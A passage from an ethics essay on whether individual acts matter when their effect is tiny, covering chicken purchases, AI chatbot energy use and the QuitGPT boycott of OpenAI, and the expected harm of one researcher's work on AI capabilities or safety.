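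However, some acts seem wrong even if they affect nobody else. Budolfson accepts that it is wrong to watch child pornography even if watching it changes nothing outside the viewer's home. If eating an animal is disrespectful in itself, as some people believe, the shopper has a similar reason not to buy chicken. But that reason would apply equally to a chicken that had lived well, so it doesn't explain why factory farming seems to make the purchase worse.

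Schwarz (2025), in *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism*, suggests that people responding to the inefficacy objection have usually tried to prove too much. On the view she calls new ethical veganism, being vegan is morally good but not necessarily obligatory. In one version, it is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires, like giving a kidney to a stranger. In another, it is a virtue. In a third, it is one way to fulfil an imperfect duty, which, like the duty to help people in need, leaves people some choice about how and when to fulfil it.

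On some of the weaker accounts, it can be admirable not to buy chicken even if buying it would not be wrong, because abstaining makes a small contribution to a good cause or reflects a wish to keep one's distance from a cruel industry. People who think that factory farming is an atrocity may find this far too mild. Schwarz could reply that producers can be acting terribly while a customer who has no effect on them does nothing wrong.

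### What if abstaining were expensive?

Most people in rich countries could give up chicken without much sacrifice. Barrett and Raskoff cite evidence that vegan diets there are usually cheaper. If giving up chicken only makes dinner slightly less enjoyable, even a fairly weak reason to do so may be enough. The accounts differ more about someone who would have to spend an extra $3,000 a year to avoid it, perhaps because she has a medical condition and few shops nearby.

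Parfit's principle leaves open how to weigh the $3,000. If we compare it with all the suffering that chicken buyers cause together, almost no sacrifice would be too large. It seems more sensible to count only her share. If she would otherwise eat 25 chickens a year, her share is about 19 birds, so she would be paying about $158 a bird. She might do more good by giving the money to a campaign for better conditions on farms.

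The reason to help depends on how much the shopper's abstaining could contribute, so if Asker is right, it would be far too weak to justify the expense. Avoiding complicity can require great sacrifices of some people. An airman who knows that a raid is meant to kill civilians should perhaps refuse to fly even if he will go to prison for it. But he would be joining the killing intentionally, whereas the shopper is at most contributing a little money to an industry that doesn't need it.

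Barrett and Raskoff limit what fairness requires. They compare people for whom veganism would be a real hardship to people in severe poverty who ride the train without paying. Also, someone facing a bill of $3,000 isn't taking advantage of vegans who pay nothing extra. Barrett and Raskoff allow that someone may eat a little meat if avoiding it completely would add a large burden and achieve little. For example, a person whose social life revolves around meals with family may sometimes eat what the family eats, but this doesn't excuse buying chicken when she eats alone.

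They find it harder to say whether someone who gives generously to animal charities must also give up meat. On a very undemanding view of morality, once she has given enough, she may eat what she likes. They think more demanding views would still require her to change her diet, because she has to eat something anyway and vegan food needn't take money or time away from her other projects. That argument doesn't apply to the person who would have to find another $3,000.

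Integrity can lead people to give up far more than $3,000, and we often admire them for it. But it usually explains why a particular person can't bring herself to do something, not why everyone else must refuse too. If abstaining is an imperfect duty, as one version of Schwarz's proposal allows, someone could keep eating chicken and do their part for animals in a way they can afford.

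## Using and boycotting AI products

People who give up a chatbot usually hope to reduce data centres' electricity use or change how the company that makes it behaves. Each request adds a little to electricity use, much as each car journey adds to emissions. The company's conduct depends on a few executives, and one lost customer can affect it only by adding to the pressure on them.

### The electricity for one request

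Google estimated in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much electricity as nine seconds of television. The estimate covers the AI chips, the computers around them, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and overheads such as cooling. It doesn't cover requests for images or video, as Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) notes. It also leaves out training the model, storing data, external networks and users' own devices, according to Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*. The median doesn't reflect the heaviest requests, so the average could be much higher.

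Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given a similar figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, CBS News reports, but he didn't explain how OpenAI calculated it. One outside estimate for GPT-5, made without OpenAI's internal data, went as high as 40 Wh per prompt, according to Peters (2025).

An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, may call a model many times for one request. *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents* (2025) estimated that one action on a website, such as clicking a button, takes 0.49 Wh for an agent built on small open models and 5.78 Wh for one built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is theoretical because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's specifications. At an average of 7.3 actions per task, the two agents would use about 3.6 Wh and 42 Wh, respectively.

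The table shows the annual carbon dioxide emissions that each figure implies for someone who makes 20 requests a day, or 7,300 a year, and compares them with the 18 kg from one pleasure drive. The calculation uses 400 g of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour (kWh), which is close to the American average.

| Type of request | Energy per request | Energy per year | Carbon dioxide per year | Equivalent in drives |
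|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini text prompt (Google) | 0.24 Wh | 1.8 kWh | 0.7 kg | 0.04 |
| ChatGPT query (Altman) | 0.34 Wh | 2.5 kWh | 1 kg | 0.06 |
| Task for an agent using small models | 3.6 Wh | 26 kWh | 10 kg | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 prompt (high outside estimate) | 40 Wh | 292 kWh | 117 kg | 6.5 |
| Task for an agent using GPT-4 (theoretical) | 42 Wh | 308 kWh | 123 kg | 6.8 |

A year of ordinary use does far less damage than one afternoon of driving, according to the providers' figures. Google's carbon estimate is even lower, at 0.03 g per prompt, because it accounts for the clean electricity Google buys. At that rate, 82 years of prompts would match the emissions from the drive. But someone who hands long tasks to agents all day could use as much electricity as the last row of the table shows, or more.

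Agents can also need more energy for each word they produce. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per token (a word or part of a word) as a fully loaded server. The agent processes a growing record of its earlier steps, and the chips sit idle while it waits for other software. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared asking a model directly with using one, two or four agents, and found that energy use generally rose with complexity. But *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a research review, calls agents' energy use "largely unexplored". It suggests measuring energy per successful task, since an agent that uses little energy but fails at the task hasn't saved any.

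### Average and marginal electricity

Google's figure is an average that includes a share of the energy used by idle machines, so one more prompt adds less than that in the short run. *Where Does the Energy Go?* found that a server was 3.2 times as efficient when handling 16 requests a second as when handling one, because it processed requests together. It used about five times as much energy in total, so each of the extra 15 requests added only about a quarter of the energy that the first one needed.

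Over time, providers buy more machines as demand grows. A single prompt has a tiny chance of bringing forward the purchase of another server, just as one airline passenger might lead to an extra flight. If a user doesn't know how close the provider is to buying one, the average effect per prompt is a reasonable estimate of her expected effect. That estimate would be too high if the provider were short of chips and used any she freed by not using the product to serve other customers or train models.

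### A small share of 485 terawatt-hours

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. Someone who sent 20 Gemini prompts a day would account for about one part in 277 billion of that. If all of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users sent 20 prompts a day, at Google's figure for electricity per prompt, they would use 1.6 TWh a year and emit about 630,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At Bressler's rate of one death per 4,434 tonnes, a year of those emissions would eventually kill about 140 people, even though each user would emit less than a kilogram.

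But 1.6 TWh is a third of one per cent of 485 TWh. Data centres also store files, stream video, run business software and train AI models, and many have little to do with AI. Dividing the whole 485 TWh among chatbot users therefore greatly exaggerates the effect of a text prompt.

Total energy use can grow even while the energy per prompt falls. Google says its median prompt used 33 times less energy in 2025 than a year earlier. Such savings reduce total consumption only if people don't respond by making many more requests or giving the models longer tasks.

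### The QuitGPT campaign

People who object to how an AI company behaves can stop paying it. Dozens of left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties started a boycott of ChatGPT called QuitGPT in late January 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump, and that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was screening job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

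Some people who quit ChatGPT also had other complaints. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already frustrated with its coding and meandering replies when he learned about the donation. He might soon have cancelled anyway, in which case the campaign only made him cancel sooner.

The organisers said that more than 17,000 people had signed up by 12 February. They later claimed that 700,000 had pledged to cancel their subscriptions. According to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*, nobody has independently verified that figure.

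The campaign grew again after a dispute over military AI. On 27 February, Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified military networks. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reports that QuitGPT then claimed 1.5 million people had taken action, including people who had only shared a message or signed up on the website. By April the campaign was claiming over four million petition signatures, according to The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026), but neither figure is a count of cancelled subscriptions.

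### What people did with the app

Better evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in one day on Saturday 28 February. Over the next few days, they averaged three times the previous month's level. The number of daily American users fell by 13% that Saturday, but the weekend probably explains part of the fall, since the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, daily use rose by 3% on the Monday.

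ChatGPT uninstalls were still 413% higher in March than a year before, and 132% higher in April, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*. But ChatGPT also had 78% more monthly users in April than a year earlier, so uninstalls per user had risen by only about 30%.

Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used email receipts to track Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of the 40,857 who weren't also paying for Claude still subscribed to ChatGPT, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who were paying for both. YipitData may have missed some cancellations, and it gives no figures for an earlier six-month period for comparison, so we can't tell how many of these people left because of the boycott.

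### What OpenAI changed

On 2 March, three days after reaching its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI added a clause to it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the clause makes explicit that the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman admitted the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

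The timing suggests that public anger had some effect, but it doesn't show that cancellations did. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention the boycott, and journalists, lawyers and employees of AI companies were criticising the deal too. Three days was too short for anyone to know how much revenue OpenAI would lose, but its executives could see the bad publicity at once, including a 775% rise in one-star reviews in Apple's app store on the Saturday.

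The change was also limited. The new clause rules out "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, which leaves open whether it covers data that the military collects incidentally. The contract still lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, subject to its stated limits, and the new clause does not address Brockman's donations or immigration enforcement.

### How much 700,000 subscriptions are worth

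If all 700,000 pledges were genuine and each person would otherwise have paid $20 a month for a year, OpenAI lost $168 million (700,000 × $20 × 12). In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto puts the company's annualised revenue in late 2025 at more than $20 billion, so the loss would be less than 0.84% of that revenue.

The true loss was probably smaller. Based on YipitData's figures, about 3.6% of subscribers leave each month, so the average person who pledged would have paid for only about ten of the twelve months, even without the boycott. That reduces the loss to about $139 million. OpenAI also saves the cost of answering these people's questions. On 27 February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, about 650 times the upper estimate of the loss.

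A single cancellation costs OpenAI at most $240 a year, and Kagan's argument about chickens does little to show that it matters more than that. A butcher with a higher threshold for reordering places a larger order, which offsets the lower chance that any one purchase triggers it, but a contract clause protects the same people whether winning it takes ten thousand cancellations or ten million.

Suppose OpenAI would accept a stricter contract if enough people cancelled their subscriptions, and that the contract would be worth $10 million to the people it protects. A subscriber thinks the number of cancellations needed is equally likely to be anything up to two million, and expects the actual number to fall in that range. She has a 1 in 2 million chance of being decisive, so her cancellation is worth $5 in expectation. If the number needed could be anything up to 50 million, her cancellation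 is worth 20 cents. Five dollars may justify the few minutes it takes to switch to an equally good chatbot, but 20 cents probably doesn't.

Alberto tries to estimate the number of people needed from an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which a minority of 25% could overturn a group's convention. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would be 225 million people. Alberto admits that the experiment involved small groups whose members had to coordinate. ChatGPT users, however, can leave without coordinating with each other, and OpenAI might change a policy long before it lost a quarter of them.

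### Why growth doesn't settle the question

OpenAI kept growing after QuitGPT began. About a month later, on the day of the Pentagon agreement, the company said it had over 50 million consumer subscribers and that January and February were on track to be record months for new subscribers, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, about double its level in late 2025.

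The boycott may still have had an effect, because we don't know how fast OpenAI would have grown without it. If the company would otherwise have gained three million subscribers in March and the boycott prevented 700,000 of those gains, it would still have gained 2.3 million. Ordinary cancellations also make such a loss hard to detect. If 3.6% of 50 million subscribers leave each month, that is 1.8 million people, some of whom will say they are boycotting.

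A decline in ChatGPT's use doesn't prove that the boycott worked either, because ChatGPT was already losing market share before the Pentagon deal. Its share of American mobile use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. In *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, Nolan (2026) attributes this decline to competition from companies such as Google.

OpenAI has better evidence, because it asks people why they are leaving. When Stephen cancelled, he answered its survey by telling the company not to "support the fascist regime". A farm can't tell from an unsold chicken whether the customer was worried about animals or wanted fish instead. People who cancel may have more influence on a company's conduct if they give a reason.

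### Moving to a rival

QuitGPT recommends several privacy-focused and open-source chatbots, but also Gemini and Claude. A subscriber who moves $20 a month from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google leaves the industry's revenue unchanged. If she worries about the dangers of advanced AI in general, she has mostly changed which company's AI development she helps fund. This is close to pre-emption, except that she pays the replacement herself. Alberto welcomes the extra competition between AI companies, but someone who fears a race between them may think it makes matters worse.

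Switching makes more sense for someone who wants companies to refuse certain kinds of work. According to Farrant, Anthropic risked losing a $200 million Pentagon contract by refusing such work. If the Pentagon would have paid the whole sum in one year, about 830,000 new subscribers at $20 a month would replace that revenue. Customers can make a refusal less costly, and other companies may notice. But Anthropic had the contract, so someone who objects to all military use of AI had little reason to choose it.

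Claude gained users, though the Pentagon dispute was only one cause. Surveys by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found that 3.0% of American adults used Claude weekly in early March, and two later surveys put the share at 4.4% and 4.3%. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, and also credits new products and viral marketing. The steepest growth began in late January, a month before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands.

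### Lost sales and damaged reputations

Some boycotts reduce sales. After the American beer Bud Light worked with a transgender influencer in 2023, marketing researchers found that purchases fell by about 28% over three months. In 2020, by contrast, customers threatened to boycott the food company Goya because its chief executive had praised Trump. Trump's supporters responded by buying more of its products, and sales rose by 22% before returning to normal within three weeks.

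The historian Rutger Bregman, who supports QuitGPT, argues that the Bud Light boycott and the 1977 boycott of Nestlé succeeded because they were "narrow and easy", with a clear target and good alternatives. Quitting ChatGPT is easy, but QuitGPT has broader aims than the Nestlé boycott had. The Nestlé campaigners wanted the company to change how it sold baby formula, and they suspended the boycott in 1984 when it agreed to follow an international code. QuitGPT's supporters object to political donations, immigration enforcement and military contracts, so OpenAI could concede on one issue and still face a boycott over the others.

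Boycotts may persuade most companies by threatening their reputations rather than by reducing their sales. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. He found that companies were more likely to make concessions when a boycott attracted a lot of press coverage, and when their reputations had already declined. He also found that share prices fell by nearly 1% for each day of national press coverage. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in February 2026, so a 1% fall would be $7.3 billion, over 40 times the upper estimate of lost subscriptions. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock exchange, but a company that hopes to sell shares to the public has reason to care about its reputation.

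If King is right, a person who cancels may do more by helping to keep the boycott in the news than by withholding $240 a year. She may also be able to influence a larger budget than her own. If she persuaded her employer to drop a contract worth a million dollars a year, the supplier would lose about as much revenue as if 4,200 people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions.

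## How much one researcher changes the risk from AI

A researcher at an AI company has more direct influence over the technology than a customer does, but she can still say that the work would go on almost unchanged without her. To estimate her effect on the risk, we need to know:

1. what share of the field's research she does
2. how much progress slows down when the field has fewer researchers
3. how much of her work somebody else would do if she declined the job
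4. how much sooner dangerous AI therefore arrives
5. how much a year's delay would change the chance of a catastrophe.

There is some evidence about the second item and very little about the last.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses assumed numbers to show the method. Suppose that 10,000 equally productive people do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and that one of them is deciding whether to do it for the next five years.

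1. Without her, the field has 0.01% less labour.
2. The labour elasticity is the percentage by which progress speeds up when labour increases by 1%. If it is 0.4, progress without her is 0.004% slower.
3. Over five years, or 43,800 hours, the field falls behind by about 1.75 hours.
4. Suppose that a year's delay would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, perhaps because it gave people more time to make AI safe. A delay of 1.75 hours, or one five-thousandth of a year, then lowers the chance by two in a million.
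5. With eight billion people alive, that is about 16,000 expected deaths.
6. If other people would do four-fifths of her work anyway, she brings AI forward by only 21 minutes, and the figure falls to 3,200.

She will almost certainly kill nobody. The 3,200 deaths are an expected number, based on a chance of about 1 in 2.5 million that she makes the difference between extinction and survival. If she thought that chances so small don't count, she would ignore this one. The figure leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

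Even 21 minutes could matter. If safety researchers are going to discover a fatal flaw at some unpredictable moment, there is a tiny chance that they will discover it in the last 21 minutes before a company releases the system. The expected harm is large because so much is at stake, as with the driver who brought warming forward by 18 millionths of a second.

### Waiting for the chips

If we divided five years of progress equally among 10,000 researchers, each would get credit for about 4.4 hours. One researcher's marginal effect in the example is only 1.75 hours, because researchers need computing power as well as ideas.

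Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week and its 50 researchers each propose two. If it hires another researcher who also proposes two, it has to drop the two least promising of the 102. Dividing the experiments equally among the researchers would credit her with about two, but her marginal effect is only the improvement from running the best 100 of the 102 instead of the original 100.

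*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate labour's elasticity from spending. If a company could make faster progress by moving a dollar from chips to staff, it would. When no such move helps, labour's share of research spending equals its elasticity. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, which suggests an elasticity of about 0.33.

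Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labour. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster. That implies an average elasticity of progress with respect to labour of between 0.10 and 0.44 (900^0.10 is about 2, and 900^0.44 is about 20). Most of them said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments, and one said their company already had a backlog. But the interviewers found all five through their own contacts, and the first extra researcher might add more than these averages suggest.

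*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour can replace computing power. It uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. In the first model, a 1% change in relative prices changed that ratio by about 2.6%, which means that companies can easily substitute one for the other. The second model counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its newest AI models. These experiments need more computing power as the AI models grow. In this model the figure was about zero, so extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

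The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Even under the second model, another researcher adds a full share of progress at a company that has idle chips because it can't find enough people to use them.

An elasticity of 0.4 may still be too high, because AI also improves when companies train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, while the computing power used for training grows four- or fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for about 42% of the combined improvement. If researchers affect only that part, the elasticity falls from 0.33 to about 0.14, and the 3,200 expected deaths in the example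 become about 1,100. The true effect is larger if better algorithms also attract funding for larger models.

### Filling the vacancy

If the researcher declines the job, the company will probably offer it to its second choice. But that person may come from another AI company, leaving a vacancy there. To find out how much labour the field loses, we have to follow the chain of vacancies until somebody joins from outside the field or a post stays empty.

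The formula for chicken purchases works here with supply and demand swapped. Suppose that a 1% rise in pay increases the number of people willing to do this work by 2% and reduces the number of researchers companies want to employ by 0.5%. If one person stays out of the field, pay rises very slightly and the total number of researchers falls by 0.5/(2 + 0.5), or 0.2. These figures are one way to arrive at the example's assumption that others would do four-fifths of the work. In the short run, supply may respond much less to pay because few people have the necessary training. If a 1% rise in pay increased supply by only 0.2%, the field would lose about 0.7 of a researcher.

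Even if nobody fills the post, the company still has her salary to spend. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that companies spend each dollar where it adds most to progress, the last dollar spent on chips adds as much as the last dollar spent on staff. The company could then replace most of a typical researcher's contribution by renting more chips, if any were available. The elasticity already accounts for her colleagues using the computing time she frees up, so counting that again as replaceability would understate her effect.

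An exceptional researcher is harder to replace, because she may be worth far more to the company than her salary. Suppose the best 1% of the 10,000 researchers produce half the progress. Each of those 100 people has 50 times the average effect, or 800,000 expected deaths before allowing for replaceability. Each of the other 9,900 has about half the average, or 8,000. A newcomer who doesn't know which group she will join should use the average of 16,000, even though her actual effect will probably be smaller. After a few years in the job, she should be able to estimate her own effect better.

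### A growing field and automated research

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of staff at leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. If this continues, the researcher's five years of work will matter less than the example suggests. A field of 10,000 people can do five person-years of work in 4.4 hours, but a field of 100,000 can do it in 26 minutes. If the field reaches that size just before dangerous AI arrives, the delay from her absence will be about a tenth as long.

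AI systems also do a growing share of the research. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. If AI supplied 26% of the whole field's labour, each of the 10,000 human researchers would supply about 1 part in 13,500 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the estimate of 3,200 expected deaths would fall to about 2,400. But Claude leads this work under human supervision, so the index doesn't measure how much human labour Claude replaces.

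The remaining human work could also become more important. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that complement one another, including a share that only humans can do, which shrinks as AI improves. Suppose a project takes ten days each of coding, experiments and human judgement. If AI reduces the coding to almost nothing, the project takes about 20 days. A person who shortens the human part by one day then saves a twentieth of the total time instead of a thirtieth. But experiments now take up half the project, and adding researchers doesn't make the chips run faster.

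A researcher who works before this automation can also affect what happens after it. If she helps the field develop automated researchers an hour earlier, everything they discover may come an hour earlier too. Her contribution doesn't shrink just because they later do most of the work, as it would if the field had grown for unrelated reasons.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the estimate of 3,200 expected deaths. The range for the elasticity comes from Forethought's interviews, and the other ranges are guesses.

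| Input | In the example | Low value | Expected deaths | High value | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her share of the field's research | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 320 | 1 in 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Labour elasticity | 0.4 | 0.1 | 800 | 0.44 | 3,520 |
| Part of her work that nobody else would do | 20% | 2% | 320 | 100% | 16,000 |
| Time she spends in the job | 5 years | 1 year | 640 | 10 years | 6,400 |
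| Fall in extinction risk from a year's delay | 1 percentage point | 0.01 points | 32 | 5 points | 16,000 |

Economists have studied the elasticity more than any other input, but varying it changes the estimate by a factor of less than five. Varying the effect of a year's delay on extinction risk changes the estimate by a factor of 500. The researcher causes 0.016 expected deaths if all the inputs take their low values and about 1.8 million if they all take their high values.

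### When delay costs lives

All these figures depend on a delay making people safer. But about 62 million people die each year, and very advanced AI might find cures for many of the diseases that kill them. If it could prevent every death, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. In the example, the same delay saves 80 million expected lives by lowering the risk of extinction. The net saving would be 18 million, and the researcher's 3,200 expected deaths would fall to about 720. If a year's delay lowered the risk by less than about 0.78 percentage points, she would save lives by speeding AI up.

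Some supporters of faster development compare it to a risky operation for a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that AI could cure ageing and keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. People would then live for about another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that AI kills everyone, building it immediately raises life expectancy as long as:

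(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

That is true even if p is 97%. But this compares building AI now with never building it, and one researcher can only change the date slightly. A patient could also wait for a better surgeon, but might die first.

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives people very long lives. A simple model might give each person a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to match the 40 years of remaining life. In a year's delay, 2.5% of people would then die and miss an 80% chance of a very long life, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about two percentage points. The one-point reduction in the example is too small, so on this model the researcher should speed up. However, a 1 in 40 chance implies 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. At the actual death rate, the risk needs to fall by only about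 0.6 points, so delay is better again.

The case for speed also assumes that nearly everyone would get the treatment, and that doctors wouldn't find it without such advanced AI. Even a very effective drug might need years of trials. The case also counts only the years that people alive today would live, although many of them care about what happens to their grandchildren and to humanity. If future generations count equally, extinction could mean the loss of vastly more than eight billion lives, and even a small reduction in the risk could justify a year's delay.

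The best time for a delay may be just before release, when safety researchers can test the finished system instead of its weaker predecessors. Someone could therefore favour fast progress now and a pause later. But the time a researcher saves by speeding up progress now helps with safety only if companies use it for the pause.

A delay might even make extinction more likely. A less careful company could catch up, or companies could accumulate so many chips that the next advance would be more sudden. If each year of delay raised the risk by one percentage point, the researcher in the example would prevent 3,200 expected deaths by speeding AI up. She might also reduce the risk if she worked for a careful company and helped it stay ahead of a reckless one, even though she made advanced AI arrive sooner.

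### The value of a safety researcher

The same method applies to safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the value of one more early-career safety researcher. Under assumptions that its author considers very conservative, the researcher's work is worth as much as donating a few million dollars a year to highly effective charities. The author endorses this result only as an illustration of what follows from sceptical assumptions about AI.

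*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a post on LessWrong, measures the benefit in years of life. In its median estimate, about 500 billion years are at stake and safety research has a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5%, which saves 12.5 billion years in expectation, or 5 million years for each of 2,500 researchers. Its low estimate is 8.3 million years saved by 10,000 researchers, or 830 years each.

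Critics of such estimates object that dividing by the number of researchers gives the average effect of a researcher, which is probably larger than the effect of adding one more. A field half the size would probably have more than half the present chance of success, because people would still pursue the most promising ideas. If each doubling of the field adds the same benefit, one more researcher in a field of 2,500 adds only about an eighth of the average, which reduces the estimate from 5 million years to about 640,000.

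Returns needn't diminish in this way. A small field may lack the people to form a complete team, and the person who fills the gap could contribute more than the average researcher. But if safety organisations are short of money or managers rather than applicants, a new researcher may only take a job that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good. If the rejected candidate then goes into capabilities research, hiring the new researcher could increase the risk.

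Safety research can also speed up AI directly, for example by making models more reliable and therefore easier to sell. Suppose a safety researcher lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, which prevents 8,000 expected deaths, and each year of delay lowers that chance by one percentage point, as in the capabilities example. She then does more harm than good if her work brings dangerous AI forward by more than about 53 minutes. Safety research could also do harm by convincing executives that a dangerous system was safe.

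### Deciding with uncertain numbers

A researcher can't deal with this uncertainty just by choosing the most plausible value for each input. The estimate of 3,200 deaths comes from one set of assumptions. If she gives even a 1% chance to the extreme case of 1.8 million deaths, that possibility alone adds about 18,000 deaths to her expected effect. So her answer may depend mostly on how much probability she gives to assumptions she thinks are probably wrong.

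Uncertainty about whether a delay would lower or raise the risk, by contrast, reduces the expected harm. If she thinks a year's delay has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, the expected harm falls from 3,200 deaths to 640. Nath's objection about radical uncertainty is stronger here than it was for chicken, because there are no market data for judging which effect is more likely. Someone with no better reason to choose 60% than 40% would have to decide on other grounds.

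But some decisions don't require a precise estimate. Suppose the researcher plans to give $100,000 of her salary to charity each year, and a charity can save a life for $5,000. Over five years, she would save 100 lives. Under the example's other assumptions, that would outweigh the harm only if a year's delay lowered the chance of extinction by less than about 0.03 percentage points. If she is confident the true figure is higher, she can reject this justification for the job without knowing whether it is half a point or two points.

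Comparing similar jobs is easier still. Suppose two capabilities jobs are alike except that others would do 90% of the researcher's work in the first and 70% in the second. The first job then has a third of the effect of the second. This ratio holds whether a year's delay changes the risk by five percentage points or a hundredth of one. If she thinks faster AI is dangerous, the first job is less harmful. She does need to estimate the value of delay to compare a capabilities job with a safety job, because the benefit of the safety job depends mainly on whether the research succeeds.

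## Whether AI researchers should refuse, stay or act together

In early 2023, Andy Matuschak, who designs experimental software, had a growing list of ideas for products built on AI models. He feared that AI was advancing faster than society could cope with, and wondered whether he should build any of these products. Someone in San Francisco told him not to worry because "you're just not that important".

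### The effects Matuschak found

In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), Matuschak largely accepts that his direct effect is too small to matter. But young designers look up to him, and some might move into AI after seeing his work. Startups also copy his designs. He relies on this because he leaves it to others to turn his research into products, but he doesn't expect them to share his scruples. Their success would attract more investors to AI. Some of these designers and investors would have turned to AI anyway, but his total effect is still larger than the effect of one piece of reading software.

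Matuschak then considers the rule that seems to permit his project, that inventing with AI is fine if the use is low-risk and highly beneficial. If everybody followed it, he thinks people could lose their jobs at an unprecedented rate. The opposite rule, never to invent a tool that displaces jobs, would have forbidden the steam engine. A compromise would forbid tools that displace workers much faster than retraining, new work and welfare can absorb them, but nobody could apply it without predicting the future. Sinnott-Armstrong rejected the "what if everybody did that?" test because it would condemn staying childless. Matuschak uses it more cautiously, to look for harms he had missed.

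He ends with a set of tentative limits on his own work:

- He will publish or deploy an AI system only if he thinks it is likely to be of significant social benefit.
- He won't promote other people's AI systems uncritically on social media.
- He won't work on a system that is likely to displace jobs directly, that someone could turn directly into a weapon, or that could cause disastrous accidents.
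- He will try to give the public some say in how he releases his first AI project.
- He will stop working on AI if he believes the work is corrupting him.

He thinks his reading software is acceptable for now, within these limits. Most of them require little sacrifice from him, so even a small expected harm could justify them. The ban on displacing jobs requires a larger sacrifice, because it stops him from working on self-driving cars, which might save many lives. The remark about his unimportance doesn't help him with that choice, because if he would barely change when self-driving cars arrive, he would barely change either the number of drivers who lose their jobs or the number of people who die on the roads.

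### Adding to a danger that already exists

AI companies can make a similar excuse. When a company considers releasing a powerful model, it can ask how much the model would add to the danger from models other companies have already built. People in AI policy call this added danger the marginal risk. Some critics think companies use the idea to excuse recklessness.

They compare an AI company to a laboratory that does gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Suppose the laboratory's security is so bad that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct would obviously still be unacceptable if it discovered that another laboratory was just as careless.

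That is true, but marginal reasoning gives the same answer. Together, the two laboratories have a 1.99% chance of starting at least one pandemic each month. The second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points of that, almost as much as the 1 point it would add if it were the only one.

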